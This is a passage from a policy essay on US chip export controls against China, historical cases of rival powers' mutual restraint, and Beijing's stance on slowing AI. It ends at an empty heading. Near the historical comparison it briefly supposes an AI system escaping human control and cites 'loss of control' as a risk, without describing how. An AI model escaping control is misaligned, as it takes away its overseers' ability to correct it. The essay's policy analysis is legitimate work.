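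Enforcement is the largest uncertainty. The rule exempts compute used only for recommending content, such as choosing which video to show next. The company that runs the two largest Johor sites gets 69 percent of its revenue from a customer that ChinaTalk believes is ByteDance, which owns TikTok. If officials interpret the exemption loosely, much of the capacity at those sites could stay available. Chinese companies are also looking for ways to rent chips in the United States and Europe through local businesses with no obvious ties to China.

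The US government took four years to restrict chip rentals, which is slow for a rule meant to hold back a rival. But a government would find it easier to limit its own developers, because it can inspect their data centres and punish their managers.

### Evidence that the controls spur China on

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has argued that tighter controls speed up China's efforts to do without American chips. But the controls can't be the only reason for the growth of China's chip industry. China has invested heavily in the industry, and its main programmes, including the national chip fund and the Made in China 2025 plan, began years before the controls. Beijing has also kept out some American chips itself, withholding approval for about 600,000 H200s waiting to enter from Hong Kong, and has urged companies to buy Chinese chips.

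Companies' budget changes after the November rule are better evidence for Huang's view. Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan (about $4.5 billion) on Nvidia chips in 2027, and it is considering moving up to half of its Nvidia budget to Chinese suppliers. Alibaba and ByteDance are also shifting money, partly to chips they design themselves. But The Standard's sources also expect total AI investment by Chinese cloud companies to slow, so Chinese chipmakers are getting a larger share of a budget that is growing more slowly.

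Huawei now plans to release a new chip for training AI in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters earlier than first scheduled. It also makes up for weaker chips by connecting many of them. One of its systems can rival a leading Nvidia system on some measures, but it costs $8 million and uses up more of the chips that China is short of. DeepSeek is reportedly training its next flagship model, V5, on Huawei chips. If V5 turns out well, it will be the strongest evidence yet that China can train frontier models on its own hardware.

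The chip shortage also gives Chinese laboratories a reason to get more out of each chip, as DeepSeek has done. These efficiency gains probably do little to help China catch up, because rival laboratories with more chips can run more experiments and copy the methods that Chinese laboratories publish.

Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* argues against the controls on the grounds that the American lead shrank from 12–14 months to two or three while the controls were getting tighter. Most measurements show a longer current lead. Chinese laboratories were also renting chips and distilling American models during those years, and they might have closed the gap completely if they could have bought all the chips they wanted. But if the lead did shrink that much, that is evidence that restricting chips is not enough to preserve it.

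### How both effects can be real

Export controls can leave China short of compute without stopping it from producing an excellent model. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) compares compute to factory equipment. A company with few production lines can still make one flagship product, but not many. Similarly, a Chinese laboratory can concentrate its chips on one large training run and have few left for experiments or serving customers. The controls may therefore look like a failure when judged by the best Chinese model and a success when judged by the whole industry.

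The effects also come at different times. A laboratory loses rented chips as soon as its contract ends, but a new chip factory takes years to build. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) estimates the ratio of American to Chinese compute under two policies. Under the looser policy, Chinese companies could rent from American cloud providers. Under the stricter one, Washington would enforce its limits on renting and smuggling and stop licensing H200 sales.

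| American policy | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chip output grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looser | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Stricter | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

These figures allow a rough test of Huang's argument. If strict controls guaranteed that China's chip industry would grow quickly, and looser ones guaranteed that it would grow slowly, the United States would have five times China's compute in 2030 under either policy, and strict controls would have given it a larger advantage in 2027. On Rhodium's estimates, strict controls would therefore not leave the United States with a smaller advantage by 2030 than looser ones would. They could do so later, because American controls would no longer constrain a China that made enough of its own chips.

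The November rule may help separate the two effects because it should hurt some Chinese companies more than others. An analyst quoted by The Straits Times expects start-ups such as Moonshot and MiniMax to suffer most, while Baidu, Tencent and Alibaba have more data centres and hardware in China. If the start-ups' releases slow much more than the large companies' releases, the controls are probably responsible. American defences against distillation took effect in the same period, so researchers would also need to know how much each company had relied on distilled data.

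To measure how much export controls spurred Chinese chipmaking, researchers would need to know how many working AI chips China produces and how much high-bandwidth memory it can make or obtain. They could compare these figures with the plans Chinese companies had before each new rule. Money shifted to domestic chips is weaker evidence, because SMIC has almost no spare capacity to make more of them.

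### Whether controls buy time for restraint

Amodei argues that the size of democracies' lead over China limits how far they can slow down. If so, anything that slows China lets them slow down more. Anthropic estimates that tighter chip controls and an end to distillation could produce an American lead of 12 to 24 months. That lead would let the United States slow down for about two to four times as long as it can now without falling behind.

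The lower figure is close to the 13 months that IFP expects from the present compute gap without distillation. The upper figure, 24 months, is much harder to reach. If each doubling of the compute ratio adds 3.25 months to the lead, the United States would need about 170 times as much compute as China, even if China learned nothing from American models. Anthropic's upper figure seems to depend on its expectation that leads will grow as AI takes over more of the research.

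Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) defends the controls in a CFR interview by arguing that American politicians will find it very hard to pass rules that might reduce the US lead as long as China is close behind. He also thinks a larger gap would make Chinese companies more careful, because they will cut corners on safety if they believe they can catch up.

The second claim is doubtful. Participants who fell behind in the race experiment took more risks, and Lily Ottinger attributed Chinese laboratories' minimal safety plans to a shortage of compute. If she is right, restricting their access to chips further could make their models less safe.

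A larger lead does not oblige anyone to slow down. Anthropic postponed a training run, but the November rule did not cause the delay, because the company had told investors about it three weeks before the rule came out. Trump spoke out against regulation at the Shenzhen summit on the day the rule took effect. Several people in Washington told Qian that tighter controls would make the United States more comfortable with pacing. It is too early to say they were wrong, but so far the government has not treated the controls as a reason to slow down.

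### Whether controls make agreement harder

The controls may also convince Beijing that American talk of AI safety is a way to hold China back. The US government gave China grounds for suspicion when it said that the December 2024 rule was partly meant to delay Chinese AI. Amodei asks for a slowdown and tighter controls as parts of the same plan. A Chinese official could reasonably notice that under this plan the United States would keep its lead while slowing down, and the controls would slow China without its consent.

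China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures and said the November rule departed from what Trump and Xi had agreed, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The Foreign Ministry called the rule "economic coercion". In Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*, the academic Chen Hong describes American policy as "technological containment" driven by domestic politics.

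But Beijing has kept talking about AI despite American controls. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026) reports that in October the Commerce Ministry condemned an American order banning Chinese AI from federal civilian agencies and, in the same statement, urged Washington to make good use of the two countries' AI dialogue. Three days after Washington announced the November rule, the Chinese account of the Shenzhen summit included a promise of more cooperation on AI. It is unknown whether controls would stop China from accepting limits on its own developers, because talking requires little of either government and the two have not agreed to any such limits.

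Controls might persuade China to negotiate. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, says in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* that China badly needs to stop further controls. Washington could use this as leverage, but only if it is willing to relax the controls in return for Chinese restraint. Anthropic and McGuire want the controls mainly to preserve a lead, and someone with that aim would be reluctant to trade them away. China also has leverage, because it can restrict exports of minerals such as gallium and germanium.

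If the controls push China to make its own chips, they will make an agreement harder to verify, because foreign sales and production records will cover a shrinking share of China's compute.

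## Historical cases of restraint between rivals

Export controls slow a rival without its consent, but during the Cold War the United States and the Soviet Union also considered slowing themselves down, and sometimes did. Russian archives released some of their files after 1991, so historians can now compare what American officials feared the Soviet Union would do with what it was doing. In each case it matters which side was ahead, what one side gave up, whether the other could verify it, and how the other responded.

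### The hydrogen bomb decision

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, four years after the United States, which still had a far larger stockpile. Some American scientists and officials wanted to stay ahead by building a hydrogen bomb, which uses an atomic explosion to start nuclear fusion and can be hundreds of times as powerful. In October the government's main panel of nuclear advisers, led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, recommended against it.

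Most of the advisers wanted an unconditional American commitment not to develop the bomb, but Enrico Fermi and I. I. Rabi wanted the United States to hold back if the Soviet Union did the same. They thought American instruments would probably detect a test by a country that cheated, so the pledge would not require inspectors, whom Stalin was unlikely to admit.

President Truman never considered the second proposal. McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, wrote in The New York Review of Books in 1982 that nobody had presented it to Truman. At a seven-minute meeting on January 31, 1950, Truman asked his advisers whether the Russians could build a hydrogen bomb. They nodded, and he decided to go ahead. Bundy thought the answer was correct but that Truman should have asked a different question.

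The fullest account of the Soviet side is *Beginnings of the Soviet H-Bomb Program* by Goncharov, a physicist at the country's main weapons laboratory who used files closed to foreign scholars. He dates the government's order to work on a hydrogen bomb to June 1948, more than a year and a half before Truman's decision. The order came after the spy Klaus Fuchs delivered American designs. Soviet leaders took these as proof that the Americans were making great progress, although the main design could not work.

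American restraint on the hydrogen bomb in 1950 could not have prevented a Soviet programme from starting, but it might have left it smaller. Soviet scientists drew up plans in June 1949, and Lavrenti Beria, who ran the nuclear project, made no new administrative decisions about them until the day Truman announced the American programme. Within four days a top committee met to discuss the bomb, according to Goncharov's *The Race Accelerates*. On February 26 the Soviet government ordered a one-megaton weapon by 1954. The timing suggests that Truman's announcement sped up the Soviet programme. But the Soviet laboratory had been busy with its first atomic bomb until August 1949, and that December it ordered the recruitment of more theorists for the hydrogen bomb, so the programme would probably have grown anyway.

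Holloway, in *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets*, concludes that Truman's decision and the later American tests made the Soviet effort more urgent. But he doubted that Stalin, given his suspicious character, would have matched American restraint, according to Amok Dispatch's summary of Holloway's book *Stalin and the Bomb*. Andrei Sakharov, who designed the first Soviet hydrogen bomb, thought Moscow would have seen any American renunciation as a trick or as foolishness. EncycloSearch's *Andrei Sakharov* quotes him as saying the likely response would have been to "avoid the trap and immediately take advantage of the enemy's stupidity."

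Sakharov also dismissed the idea of an agreement, according to *Sakharov's H-bomb* (1990), an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. His opinion deserves weight, but in 1950 he was a young physicist with no part in Stalin's diplomacy. The evidence against unilateral American restraint is fairly strong. There is little evidence for or against a joint ban on hydrogen bomb tests, because neither government raised the idea with the other.

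Soviet work on the hydrogen bomb also depended on American progress. By early 1954, Soviet scientists had given up on Fuchs's design and could not make their own much more powerful. They had considered a two-stage bomb but doubted that they could make one work. Then the American Bravo test of March 1, 1954, showed that a very powerful design existed. They ruled out the designs they already knew, concluded that this one must have two stages, and found the method within two months. Without the American test, they would probably have taken longer, whatever Stalin or his successors intended.

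How long the United States could safely have delayed testing a hydrogen bomb depends on which Soviet test counts as catching up. The United States first tested one in November 1952, and the Soviet Union tested a kind of hydrogen bomb nine months later. *Sakharov's H-bomb* treats that device as a large boosted atomic bomb and dates the first Soviet test of a design like the American one to November 1955, three years after the American test.

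The Americans took 33 months from Truman's decision to pursue the hydrogen bomb to their first test. If they had started only after the Soviet test of August 1953 and worked at the same pace, they would have tested in May 1956, six months after the Soviets tested a two-stage bomb. Herbert York, a physicist who later directed weapons research at the Pentagon, argued that even such a delay would have been safe because the United States had so many atomic bombs. Bundy found this technically persuasive, but he thought no president could have survived the political damage if the Soviet Union had appeared to build the bomb first.

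### The missile gap

Seven years after Truman's decision, the United States began racing against a Soviet missile force that barely existed. In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on a rocket designed to carry a warhead to America. American intelligence estimated in 1958 that the Soviet Union could have 500 intercontinental missiles by about 1962. John F. Kennedy made this "missile gap" an issue in the 1960 election. Khrushchev encouraged the mistake by boasting about his missiles to hide how few he had.

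American satellites began photographing Soviet territory in August 1960. A year later, intelligence analysts cut their estimate of Soviet long-range missile launchers to between 10 and 25, and even that was probably too high. The United States was ahead and could have built more slowly. But Kennedy had already enlarged the missile programme, and the United States went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles. The lower estimate did not stop the race because by then the armed services, the manufacturers and Congress all wanted the missiles.

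The atomic bomb project began out of fear of a German bomb. According to FAS (1994), the newsletter of the Federation of American Scientists, British scientists learned by the summer of 1943 that Germany was not going to get one. They made little effort to tell the Americans, who didn't accept what they were told.

Estimates of Chinese AI rest on better evidence than these, because anyone can test a released model. But estimates of unreleased Chinese models, or of Beijing's plans, are closer to the guesses of 1958.

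### Kennedy's speech and the test ban

In 1962 the psychologist Charles Osgood proposed Graduated Reciprocation in Tension-Reduction (GRIT), a way for hostile states to begin showing restraint without trusting each other. One state announces a conciliatory step in advance, explains that it is part of a deliberate policy of reducing tension, and invites the other to reciprocate. It takes the step whether or not the other has agreed, and keeps taking such steps for some time even without an immediate response. Each step should be small and reversible enough not to endanger the state that takes it, as the Belfer Center explains. Osgood suggested, for example, making the American early-warning system work in both directions to show that the United States did not intend to strike first, according to *Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit* (1961).

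In March 1958 the Soviet Union offered to stop nuclear tests if the United States and Britain did too. All three stopped seven months later, after hurrying through many more tests. The pause lasted nearly three years, until the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961 with a series that included the largest explosion ever set off. It must have begun preparing for that series before the pause ended. *Working with the Adversary* (2023), from the American defence research organisation CNA, says that uncertainty about verification, domestic pressure to resume tests and a contest for public opinion all hampered talks on a test-ban treaty.

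Kennedy tried again on June 10, 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis. In a speech at American University, he asked Americans to reconsider their attitude toward the Soviet Union and promised that the United States would not be the first to resume nuclear tests in the atmosphere. Khrushchev let Soviet newspapers print the speech and stopped jamming Voice of America broadcasts. On June 20 the two governments agreed to set up a hotline. On July 25 they and Britain agreed on the text of a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

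Other steps followed, including parallel announcements in 1964 that both sides would make less material for nuclear bombs. The two sides consulted informally beforehand but did not negotiate these steps in detail or verify them, according to Russia Matters. Khrushchev called this "a policy of reciprocal example". Kennedy knew Osgood's book, and the sociologist Amitai Etzioni studied the episode, which he called the Kennedy experiment, as a real trial of Osgood's theory. In Etzioni's account, the exchange stalled in the autumn of 1963 partly because its success was raising public hopes faster than the administration liked, and also because West Germany objected and an election year was approaching.

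The episode is weaker evidence for Osgood's theory than its speed suggests. The three governments had been negotiating over tests since 1958, and the United States and Britain had offered a draft partial ban in 1962. Goodby, drawing on the negotiations, also stresses the role of a small federal arms control agency. Khrushchev had his own reasons to want calmer relations, including the fright of the Cuban crisis and a worsening quarrel with China, and without them the speech might have achieved little.

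Both sides also gave up less than it appeared. The treaty allowed underground tests because Moscow and Washington could not agree on how many inspections a ban on them would require. The United States carried out roughly twice as many tests after the treaty as before it. The treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout, which was one of its aims, but it hardly slowed weapons development. China and France refused to sign and kept testing in the atmosphere. A limit on AI could likewise win Chinese agreement but leave most frontier development unaffected.

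### The Soviet moratorium of 1985 to 1987

Mikhail Gorbachev stopped all Soviet nuclear tests on August 6, 1985, the fortieth anniversary of Hiroshima, and asked the United States to join him. The two arsenals were roughly equal by then, although the Soviet Union lagged in much of the technology. Gorbachev extended the halt several times and in March 1986 promised not to test until the next American test, as the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Won’t Test A-Arms if U.S. Doesn’t* reported.

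The Reagan administration refused to join Gorbachev's moratorium on nuclear tests. Time reported that officials had dismissed the proposal as propaganda, but began listening in December 1985, when Gorbachev offered to admit American inspectors to resolve doubts about cheating. The administration still refused. The State Department said a moratorium was not in the interest of American security, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gorbachev Extends Nuclear Test Moratorium Till Jan. 1*. The White House said the United States would rely on nuclear weapons for the foreseeable future, and it wanted to test them.

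The Soviet offer was partly propaganda. FBIS (1986), a US government service that monitored foreign broadcasts, judged that Gorbachev had aimed the August 1986 extension mainly at Reagan's critics in the West. But he also kept the moratorium on nuclear testing for more than eighteen months. By December 1986, Moscow had counted 24 American tests during the moratorium, according to the Los Angeles Times (1986). Documents published by the National Security Archive record that Gorbachev asked visiting congressmen why, if they thought his proposals were propaganda, they didn't accept them and test his intentions.

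In December 1986, senior Soviet officials proposed resuming nuclear tests after the first American test of 1987 (Zaykov, Sokolov et al., 1986). The Soviet government said publicly that it could not show unilateral restraint indefinitely, and it tested again in February 1987. The halt doesn't seem to have weakened the country much militarily. It even had a benefit, since American scientists from a private environmental group set up instruments near the main Soviet test site in 1986, which would have been unthinkable a few years before.

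Washington refused because it preferred a world in which both sides tested to one in which neither did, so a Soviet halt gave it no reason to stop. Fear of Soviet cheating had little to do with the refusal. Something similar had happened in 1955, when the two sides were close to agreeing on the main terms of a disarmament treaty. Evangelista (2011), in *Cooperation Theory and Disarmament Negotiations in the 1950s*, used declassified American documents to show that the United States did not want an agreement then. He concludes that the two sides were not in a prisoner's dilemma, since in that game both would gain from a deal.

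Governments can change their minds about halting nuclear tests. In October 1991 Gorbachev announced another moratorium on Soviet tests, and a year later, with the Cold War over, Congress imposed one on American tests. Neither the United States nor Russia is known to have carried out a full nuclear explosion since.

### The nuclear cuts of 1991

On September 27, 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw nearly all of its short-range nuclear weapons from foreign bases and ships, and he challenged the Soviet Union to do the same. Mikhail Gorbachev made similar pledges eight days later, and Boris Yeltsin confirmed and extended them for Russia in January 1992. Koch reports in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992* that the American stockpile fell by half between 1990 and 1994, a larger reduction than in any other period of that length.

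The pledges were not legally binding, and neither side had any way to verify them. NTI, a nuclear security nonprofit, says that the two countries withdrew perhaps 17,000 weapons but that outsiders cannot easily tell how fully they complied. American officials have since complained that Russia did not fulfill all its pledges.

Sokov and Potter explain in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives 1991-92* that Moscow's reasons for agreeing were close to Washington's. The Soviet Union was breaking up after a failed coup in August, and both governments worried about who would control thousands of small nuclear weapons scattered across its republics. The weapons had become dangerous for Gorbachev to keep, and they had lost much of their purpose once Soviet troops began leaving central Europe.

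The American initiative also took up proposals that Gorbachev had made years earlier, according to the National Security Archive (2016). Fuhrmann and Early, in *Following START*, put more weight on Bush himself, whom they consider unusually willing to take risks. If they are right, another president might have waited for a treaty with the Soviet Union, which dissolved that December.

### Biological weapons

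The United States and the Soviet Union both had advanced biological weapons by the late 1960s, according to *President Nixon's Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program* (Tucker and Mahan, 2009). In November 1969, Nixon gave up the American weapons without asking for anything in return. *Biological warfare*, in Issues in Science and Technology, suggests that American planners feared such weapons would become a cheap substitute for atomic bombs in poorer countries, and that Nixon wanted to answer criticism of the chemicals used in Vietnam. He could do this because the United States still had nuclear weapons.

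A treaty banning the development and production of biological weapons followed in 1972, but it had no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed, became one of the treaty's three official custodians, and secretly expanded its own programme, according to David Hoffman's *The Dead Hand*, excerpted in *Dead Hand* (vipulmb, 2012). A summary of Zilinskas (2016) in *Biological Weapons in Soviet Union* dates the secret decision to between 1969 and 1971. Moscow was therefore planning a new generation of weapons, based on genetic engineering, at about the time Nixon renounced American biological weapons. Ken Alibek, a senior scientist in the programme who later moved to the United States, wrote that he had assumed the Americans were cheating too, despite Nixon's public renunciation.

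In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat. Western governments strongly suspected that the Soviet Union was violating the Biological Weapons Convention, but they had no firm account from inside its weapons programme until a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989, seventeen years after the treaty was signed. Russian President Boris Yeltsin admitted the violations in 1992.

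The Soviet programme is evidence against relying on whistleblowers to expose a secret AI project. It employed tens of thousands of people. If 30,000 worked on it for seventeen years and only one gave the West a decisive account, each person's chance of doing so in a given year was about 1 in 500,000. Many staff didn't know what their work was for, so the chance must have been higher for those who did. But even if only one in a hundred knew, their chance was about 1 in 5,000, well below the 1 in 500 assumed earlier for a state that punishes leaks harshly.

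Nixon's decision was still defensible, because the United States lost little by showing restraint that the Soviet Union didn't return. The Soviet Union cheated on a huge scale for two decades but gained no decisive advantage, since the United States could deter a biological attack with nuclear weapons.

### The aerosol ban and the Montreal Protocol

In 1974 two chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, were destroying the ozone layer that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. The United States was then the largest producer. In March 1978 it banned CFC propellants in most aerosols, according to the Environmental Protection Agency's *Regulatory History of CFCs and Other Stratospheric Ozone-Depleting Chemicals (to 1993)* (1993). Canada and Sweden also acted, but most of western Europe did much less. By the mid-1980s the European Community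 had overtaken the United States as a producer.

At first, the competitors behaved as critics of unilateral restraint would expect. They changed course in September 1987, when the United States and 22 other countries signed the Montreal Protocol, agreeing to halve their use of certain CFCs by 1998. The American chemical industry had come to support an international limit, partly because it expected more regulation at home and wanted its foreign competitors to face the same rules. Companies were also developing substitutes, which would be easier to sell if everyone had to switch.

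The Montreal Protocol penalised countries that stayed outside it by banning members from importing CFCs from them, and later from exporting to them. It also gave developing countries ten more years to meet its limits. China and India held out until members created a fund in 1990 to pay for developing countries' move away from CFCs, and then joined. The arms control cases had no comparable penalties or payments, and a rival's only reward for restraint was restraint by the other side.

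Protecting the ozone layer was also worthwhile for the United States even acting alone. The EPA estimated in 1988 that the cuts would cost the country about $21 billion and bring it more than $1 trillion in benefits even if no other country took part. The United States therefore hardly faced the dilemma described earlier for treaties. Members later tightened the limits because new measurements showed more damage than they had expected. In 1992 they agreed that developed countries would stop making CFCs by 1996, according to the EPA. Scientists can check compliance by measuring CFCs in the air. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one banned CFC were rising, and traced much of the increase to eastern China, after which the emissions fell.

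### What separated the successes from the failures

The table compares the attempts that at least one government carried out.

| First mover | What it gave up | Could the rival check? | What the rival wanted | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1958 | All nuclear tests | Partly | A halt, with better verification | Both stopped, and Moscow resumed in 1961 |
| United States, 1963 | Atmospheric tests | Yes | Calmer relations and less fallout | A treaty within two months |
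| United States, 1969 | Biological weapons | No | A larger programme of its own | A treaty, which Moscow broke |
| United States, 1978 | CFCs in aerosols | Yes | To keep its sales, at first | A treaty after nine years |
| Soviet Union, 1985 | All nuclear tests | Mostly, with an offer of inspectors | To go on testing | Refusal |
| United States, 1991 | Short-range nuclear weapons | No | Safer control of its own weapons | Matching cuts within eight days |

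What the rival wanted explains these results better than verification alone. Restraint succeeded when the rival had its own reasons to give up the same thing, and verification mattered most when the rival was tempted to keep it. Gorbachev offered inspectors in 1985 and got nothing in return, while in 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union both made deep cuts that neither could check.

Osgood's rules don't explain the results very well either. Gorbachev's moratorium failed even though it followed most of them. He announced it, invited a response and continued for over a year without one. Bush's cuts worked, but they were far larger than the small first steps Osgood recommended. Osgood's method probably helps most when mistrust is the only obstacle, because it can show a rival that an offer is sincere but can't make the rival want it.

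Most of the successes also required little sacrifice. Governments gave up tests they could carry out underground, weapons they no longer needed, or spray propellants they could replace. In none of these cases did a leading power give up the technology it considered most important while its main rival was catching up. The United States came closest with the hydrogen bomb, but Truman refused to forgo it.

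These cases are too few to support firm conclusions, and they are not a representative sample. Leaders tend to try restraint when they already expect the other side to return it, so we can infer little from the success rate of these attempts about the many occasions when nobody tried. Proposals abandoned inside a government leave few traces, and Fermi and Rabi's would be almost unknown if their report had stayed secret. Undiscovered cheating makes a failure look like a success, as it did for years with the biological weapons treaty. In some cases, the entries in the column on what the rival wanted are inferred partly from what the rival later did, which makes the pattern look neater than it was. There is separate evidence of motives for 1955 and 1991, but Soviet motives in 1969 are still largely inferred.

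### How far the comparison fits AI

Frontier AI has far more commercial value than anything in the arms control cases. No company lost customers because its government stopped testing bombs in the atmosphere. CFCs are the closest parallel, and a similar number of companies were involved, with only five American firms making them in bulk in 1978. But those firms could sell a substitute to the same customers. An AI company held at today's level of capability could keep selling its existing models but would lose the profits it expected from better ones, and much of the industry's investment depends on those expected profits.

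AI development is also harder to detect than a nuclear test. Fermi and Rabi's idea relied on two facts: no country could be sure its hydrogen bomb worked without testing it, and other countries could detect the test. Training a model produces no such signal, and the same equipment can be used for both permitted and forbidden work, as in biological research. Inspectors inside laboratories could make AI development easier to detect. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention did not provide for inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a large weapons program after signing it.

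AI lies somewhere between the two kinds of case in the number of actors involved. With only two leading powers, an agreement would be simpler than one among the 23 countries that signed at Montreal. But Bush's and Gorbachev's governments owned the weapons they gave up, and each leader could order soldiers to withdraw them. Private companies own the leading AI models, so Washington would need their consent or legal power over them, and a president could not act as fast as Bush did in 1991. Outsiders might also matter more, because a laboratory outside an AI halt could threaten the balance between the two leading powers. French and Chinese nuclear tests in the atmosphere after 1963 did not threaten the balance between the superpowers.

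Two other differences affect how much a leader can risk. York's argument that the United States could safely wait on the hydrogen bomb relied on its stockpile of atomic bombs, and Nixon likewise relied on nuclear weapons. If Arbel and Tokson are right that even very advanced AI could not disarm a nuclear power, those weapons would still protect a country that fell behind in AI. If they are wrong, falling behind would be more dangerous than the earlier cases suggest. Leaders also have less time now, since the test ban took five years to negotiate and the American lead in AI is about half a year.

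The historical cases better support restraint when a technology also harms the countries that use it. Fallout and ozone loss harmed the countries that caused them, as would an AI system that escaped control, whereas a hydrogen bomb in storage mainly threatened the other side. Governments that believed this about AI would have a reason to hold back whatever their rivals did. However, governments could measure ozone loss, and they tightened the ozone treaty as the measurements got worse. Nobody has yet found a comparable way to measure the risk of losing control of AI.

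## What China says, regulates and has agreed to

In the historical cases, a rival usually matched restraint only when it had its own reasons to give up the same thing. Bessent's claim that China won't pause therefore depends partly on what Chinese leaders want from AI and fear from it. The rules they impose on Chinese companies and the agreements they make with Washington are better evidence of this than their speeches, which commit them to little.

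### Xi's speech in Shanghai

On July 17, 2026, Xi Jinping opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai, which he had never before attended in person. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies explains in DigiChina's *Forum*, a set of comments by five specialists, that Xi had made his longer remarks on AI in closed Politburo sessions and that outsiders had mostly seen only summaries of them.

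In *Full text*, the official English version, Xi (2026) urged countries to share AI openly, use it in old and new industries, and help poorer countries benefit from it. He promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years. He also asked for laws, monitoring, early warnings and emergency plans to keep AI "always under human control". He wanted AI to advance "with both speed and stability", and none of his four main points called for slowing down.

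Arcesati found one new element in the Chinese text, the phrase "loss of control" (失控), which as far as she knows Xi had never before used about AI specifically. The safety passage in the official English version doesn't contain the phrase. She is cautious about what he meant, because "control" in Chinese AI policy can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. An essay in the party's main theoretical journal the day before used an even broader idea of human control, which included preserving people's own judgment. Xi also distinguished "inherent" from "secondary" risks, which may mean he worries about flaws in the models themselves as well as misuse.

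Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group noticed that Xi gave AI safety a prominent place in the speech, where Chinese leaders used to mention it briefly at the end of a list. He had also discussed it at a national science conference a few days earlier. Lu thinks Beijing treated the safety of the most capable models as a distant problem while Chinese models were well behind. Now that they are close to the frontier, in her view, Beijing has more reason to care about safety and to look responsible to foreign customers. She doesn't claim to know which of these motives matters more.

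A speech like this sets a general direction for officials and companies. Irene Zhang of ChinaTalk doubts that Xi was giving instructions to the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator. Her colleague Jordan Schneider compared the speech to Xi's 2017 Davos speech, in which he presented China as open for business. Within weeks of Davos, Beijing was putting economic pressure on South Korea over an American missile defence system. This is a good reason to doubt promises made to foreigners, but Xi was also addressing Chinese developers and officials, who would have noticed if he had told them to slow down.

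Chinese officials have been more willing to talk about cooperating on risk. In June, Zhou Haibing, a vice minister at China's main economic planning agency, summarised Xi's message on AI safety as a call to strengthen prevention and look for ways to cooperate on regulating AI. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* quotes his remarks as a sign that the leadership's concern is real. The remarks are at least as consistent with a government that wants joint testing or warnings of accidents as with one that wants a joint limit on development.

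### An organisation for sharing AI

The day before Xi spoke, Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed an agreement to create the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), based in Shanghai. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes it as an independent organisation of governments that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. The 29 signatories included Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, along with 12 Asian and 10 African states, according to DW. EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reported that by November WAICO had 38 founding members and China had become the first to approve the agreement.

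The RCC, an intergovernmental communications body of former Soviet states, lists WAICO's main functions as harmonising technical standards, making different systems work together and supporting open-source AI. It also lists safe AI among WAICO's aims, but none of the main functions involves inspecting laboratories or limiting what they build. Support for open source would make some limits harder to enforce, since nobody can recall a model once its weights are public.

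The United States, Britain and the EU are not members, so WAICO couldn't host a bargain between the United States and China without a large change. It is more likely to affect restraint indirectly. If the United States and its allies withheld chips from countries that refused to limit AI, those countries could turn to China for models and training, though China has few advanced chips to spare. Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium China sees the organisation as a way to draw developing countries towards Chinese technology, but notes that China's earlier attempts to found such bodies have not been very successful.

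China also remains involved in Western and UN efforts. It signed the 2023 Bletchley declaration and co-sponsored a UN resolution on AI safety, according to Hajdari (2026) in *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit*. At the end of July, after the Hugging Face attack and the first signatures on the American employees' letter, she found no sign that Beijing wanted to slow AI development.

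### How Beijing answered the American calls

On September 14, two days after Amodei published his essay, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said at a press briefing that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper good global governance of AI. He called for all parties to promote "open and inclusive development". Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026) presents the remarks as a reply to Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, who had all just called for slower development.

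Guo's official answer was vague. He neither said that China would carry on at full speed nor offered to slow down if the United States did. Amodei's plan also called for tighter chip controls, so even a government that favoured a mutual limit would have had reason to reject it. The Trump administration opposes a pause, so Beijing does not seem to have received an American offer. Similarly, American officials in 1950 had expectations about how Stalin would respond to Fermi and Rabi's proposal, but they never put it to him.

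The commentators Qi interviewed two days later were blunter. Li Yong, of a Chinese trade association, said American companies were using talk of runaway AI as a face-saving excuse because their huge investments had not given them an overwhelming advantage. Zhou Mi, a researcher at a Chinese trade institute, said Americans always assume that other countries "will do to them what they would do to others". Ma Jihua predicted that no company would really slow down, but this looked weaker eleven weeks later, when Anthropic postponed a training run.

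None of the three works on AI safety or speaks for the government. *Global Times*, which printed their comments, belongs to the Communist Party's press group and has little reason to print a Chinese expert who thinks Amodei is right. Their comments show which explanation of the American debate is acceptable in party media, and probably reflect the way many officials understand that debate. They can't show how Chinese leaders would respond to a mutual proposal without tighter chip controls.

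### Chinese scientists who fear losing control

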